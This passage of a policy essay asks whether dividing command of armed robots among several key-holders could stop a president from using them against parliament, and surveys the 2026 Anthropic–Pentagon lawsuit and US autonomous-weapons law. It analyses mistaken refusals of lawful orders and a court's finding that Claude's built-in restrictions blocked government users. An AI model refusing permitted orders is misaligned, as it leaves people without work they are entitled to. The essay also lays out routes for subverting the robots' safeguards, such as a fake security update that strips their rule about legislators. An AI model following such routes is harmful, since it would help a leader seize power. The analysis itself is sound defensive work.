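4. The robots check the order against the law. Police may clear a building during a bomb threat, and a robot at the door has no way to tell that the threat is false. But the robots also have a rule against keeping legislators from meeting. Two suppliers' robots refuse. The third supplier's robots treat the bomb as an exception, and about 670 of them go in.
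5. Parliament's staff see the order within seconds and ask the constitutional court to cancel it. The court takes three hours.
6. The officers in charge of the 670 robots learn of the ruling. Some withdraw their machines. The rest of the fleet could easily remove the others, but the minister won't ask for that operation.

The president could still succeed at several of these points, mostly by deceiving or replacing people rather than by breaking the technology. But sole command would have let him put all 2,000 robots in the building at once. With divided command, he gets a third of them, he leaves a record for a court, and his officers have several hours to change their minds. Parliament would be safer still if it commanded the robots guarding its own building and could lawfully vote elsewhere.

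He might do better to start earlier, with an update labelled as a security fix that removed the rule about legislators. He would then need to fool or win over the makers, the agency and parliament's auditor, but they would have weeks to examine the update instead of ten minutes.

### Objections to divided command

**Delay.** A robot defending a city from incoming drones may have only a few seconds to act, which is too little time to collect three approvals. Officials could approve standing orders for such attacks in advance and keep the slow procedure for domestic operations against people. A president could get around the slow procedure by claiming that the people in the parliament building were foreign saboteurs.

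Some key-holders may be killed in a war, so the system needs an emergency override that works without them. Because a plotter would try to use this override, it could expire after a few hours unless parliament renewed it. South Korea has a similar rule that lets its National Assembly end martial law.

Five key-holders can collude, as Sudan's army and militia did. This is less likely if they have opposing interests, for example if the opposition chooses one of them and the president cannot dismiss the judge. But opponents who distrust each other may also block lawful orders out of spite.

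**Mistaken refusals.** If one order in 100,000 is unlawful and the robots wrongly refuse one lawful order in 1,000, they will refuse about 100 lawful orders for every unlawful one they receive. Commanders would soon treat refusals as faults and demand an override. Robots could refuse less often if they applied only a few simple rules about parliaments, courts and elections, and left the rest of the law to people.

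**Who decides what is lawful.** Lawyers in the US Justice Department tell the rest of the executive branch what the law allows. In 2002 they approved brutal interrogation methods in an opinion the department later withdrew. A robot that accepted the government's reading of the law would have obeyed orders to use those methods. If the robot's maker decides instead, a private company can veto the state's orders. Courts could decide, but they usually rule after an order has been carried out.

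Forethought also concedes that a powerful leader might remove many of the safeguards on the way to seizing power. It replies that one leader cannot remove all of them alone, and that some leaders may never consider a coup unless they see an easy opportunity. That seems right about opportunists, but a determined president with a legislative majority could probably dismantle most of the system legally.

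### The dispute over "any lawful use"

A dispute over who decides what AI may do for the military led to a lawsuit in 2026. The US Defense Department began using Anthropic's AI model, Claude, in March 2025. According to the company's court petition, reported in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the department insisted that September on having Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop all its restrictions except two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans.

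In February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Amodei three days to drop those as well, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic refused. In March Hegseth declared Claude a supply-chain risk, and the department ordered it removed within 180 days.

The department had used two different laws, and two courts reached opposite results. In California, Judge Rita Lin first blocked the label temporarily, writing that if the Pentagon had real security concerns it "could just stop using Claude" (quoted in The Week, *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight*). In August she ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic (TechRadar, *'Illegal and baseless'*).

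In September, a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the exclusion under the other law. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* that the court found Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked. The majority thought that the president and the secretary had to weigh the competing risks.

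Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case, and the administration opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree, because it has reversed rulings that had favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

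The Pentagon argued that private companies should not dictate how the military operates. Ukraine's experience with Starlink is a good reason to take that argument seriously, since nobody elected Musk or Amodei. Anthropic argued that today's models are too unreliable to make decisions about killing, but it also has a commercial interest in its reputation for caution.

The case is discouraging for Forethought's proposal to divide power through contracts between companies and governments, which it considered especially promising because they are fairly easy to put in place. The Pentagon rejected such a contract and also tried to exclude the supplier from its contractors' work. If the September ruling stands, a company that built robots to refuse orders to act against parliament might also risk exclusion. A law requiring every supplier to build in the same refusal would avoid this problem, because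 no company would be imposing its own terms.

### What American law requires in late 2026

No such law exists. The main American rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Defense Department wrote for itself and can change. It allows these weapons but requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. That phrase has lacked a clear definition, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons, though the deputy secretary can waive that review when the military need is urgent.

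In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a defence bill that would write much of this policy into law. The bill would require that operators be able to supervise autonomous systems, stop them and take manual control. The systems would have to record how they selected targets, and the department would collect reports of failures and near misses. The bill would also forbid AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon. A provision from Senator Mark Kelly aims to keep people in charge of lethal force (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*).

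These rules would help investigators after an accident or a crime. But as the Arms Control Association describes them, they do not limit how many robots one person may command or require approval from anyone outside the executive branch. The bill would also authorise a single command for robotic and autonomous systems, whose duties would include joint training and making the systems work together. That makes military sense, but if it led to shared software, having separate suppliers would offer less protection.

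The bill may not become law. The House passed its own version in July by 216 to 212, but the Senate has not taken up the committee's bill since a procedural vote failed that month, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). Defense Daily's *Defense Watch* reports that negotiators were still working on a compromise after Thanksgiving. If Congress does not finish by 3 January 2027, both versions expire and a new Congress with Democratic majorities starts again. European rules would not substitute for the bill, because the European Union's AI Act exempts military systems.

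Older laws limit how a US president can use the military at home, and they presumably cover its robots. The Posse Comitatus Act of 1878 generally forbids using the army to enforce the law. But the Insurrection Act lets the president send in troops during a rebellion or serious disorder, and the president decides whether a situation qualifies.

Private armies are illegal in every U.S. state, though the laws vary. In 1886 the Supreme Court upheld an Illinois law that barred "any body of men whatever" from forming a military company or parading with arms without permission. A court would have to decide whether one man with 1,000 armed robots counts as a body of men. Federal law has banned civilians from flying armed drones without permission since 2018, but that ban does not apply to walking robots.

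Enforcing any of these limits against a president is difficult. War on the Rocks' *The Next Congress Needs to Reclaim Its Oversight* points out that Congress cannot itself enforce its laws on an executive that ignores them, and has to cut off money, investigate or impeach, all of which require information. In late 2026 President Trump told federal contractors to notify the White House when Congress asked about their work and to coordinate with it on the answers, according to Defense Daily's *AI-Focused Defense Firms Increase Lobbying Expenditures by More Than 60 Percent*. If legislators had to ask a robot maker for its logs under that arrangement, the president would know what they were looking for before they saw them. Legislators would be better off receiving their own copy of the logs automatically.
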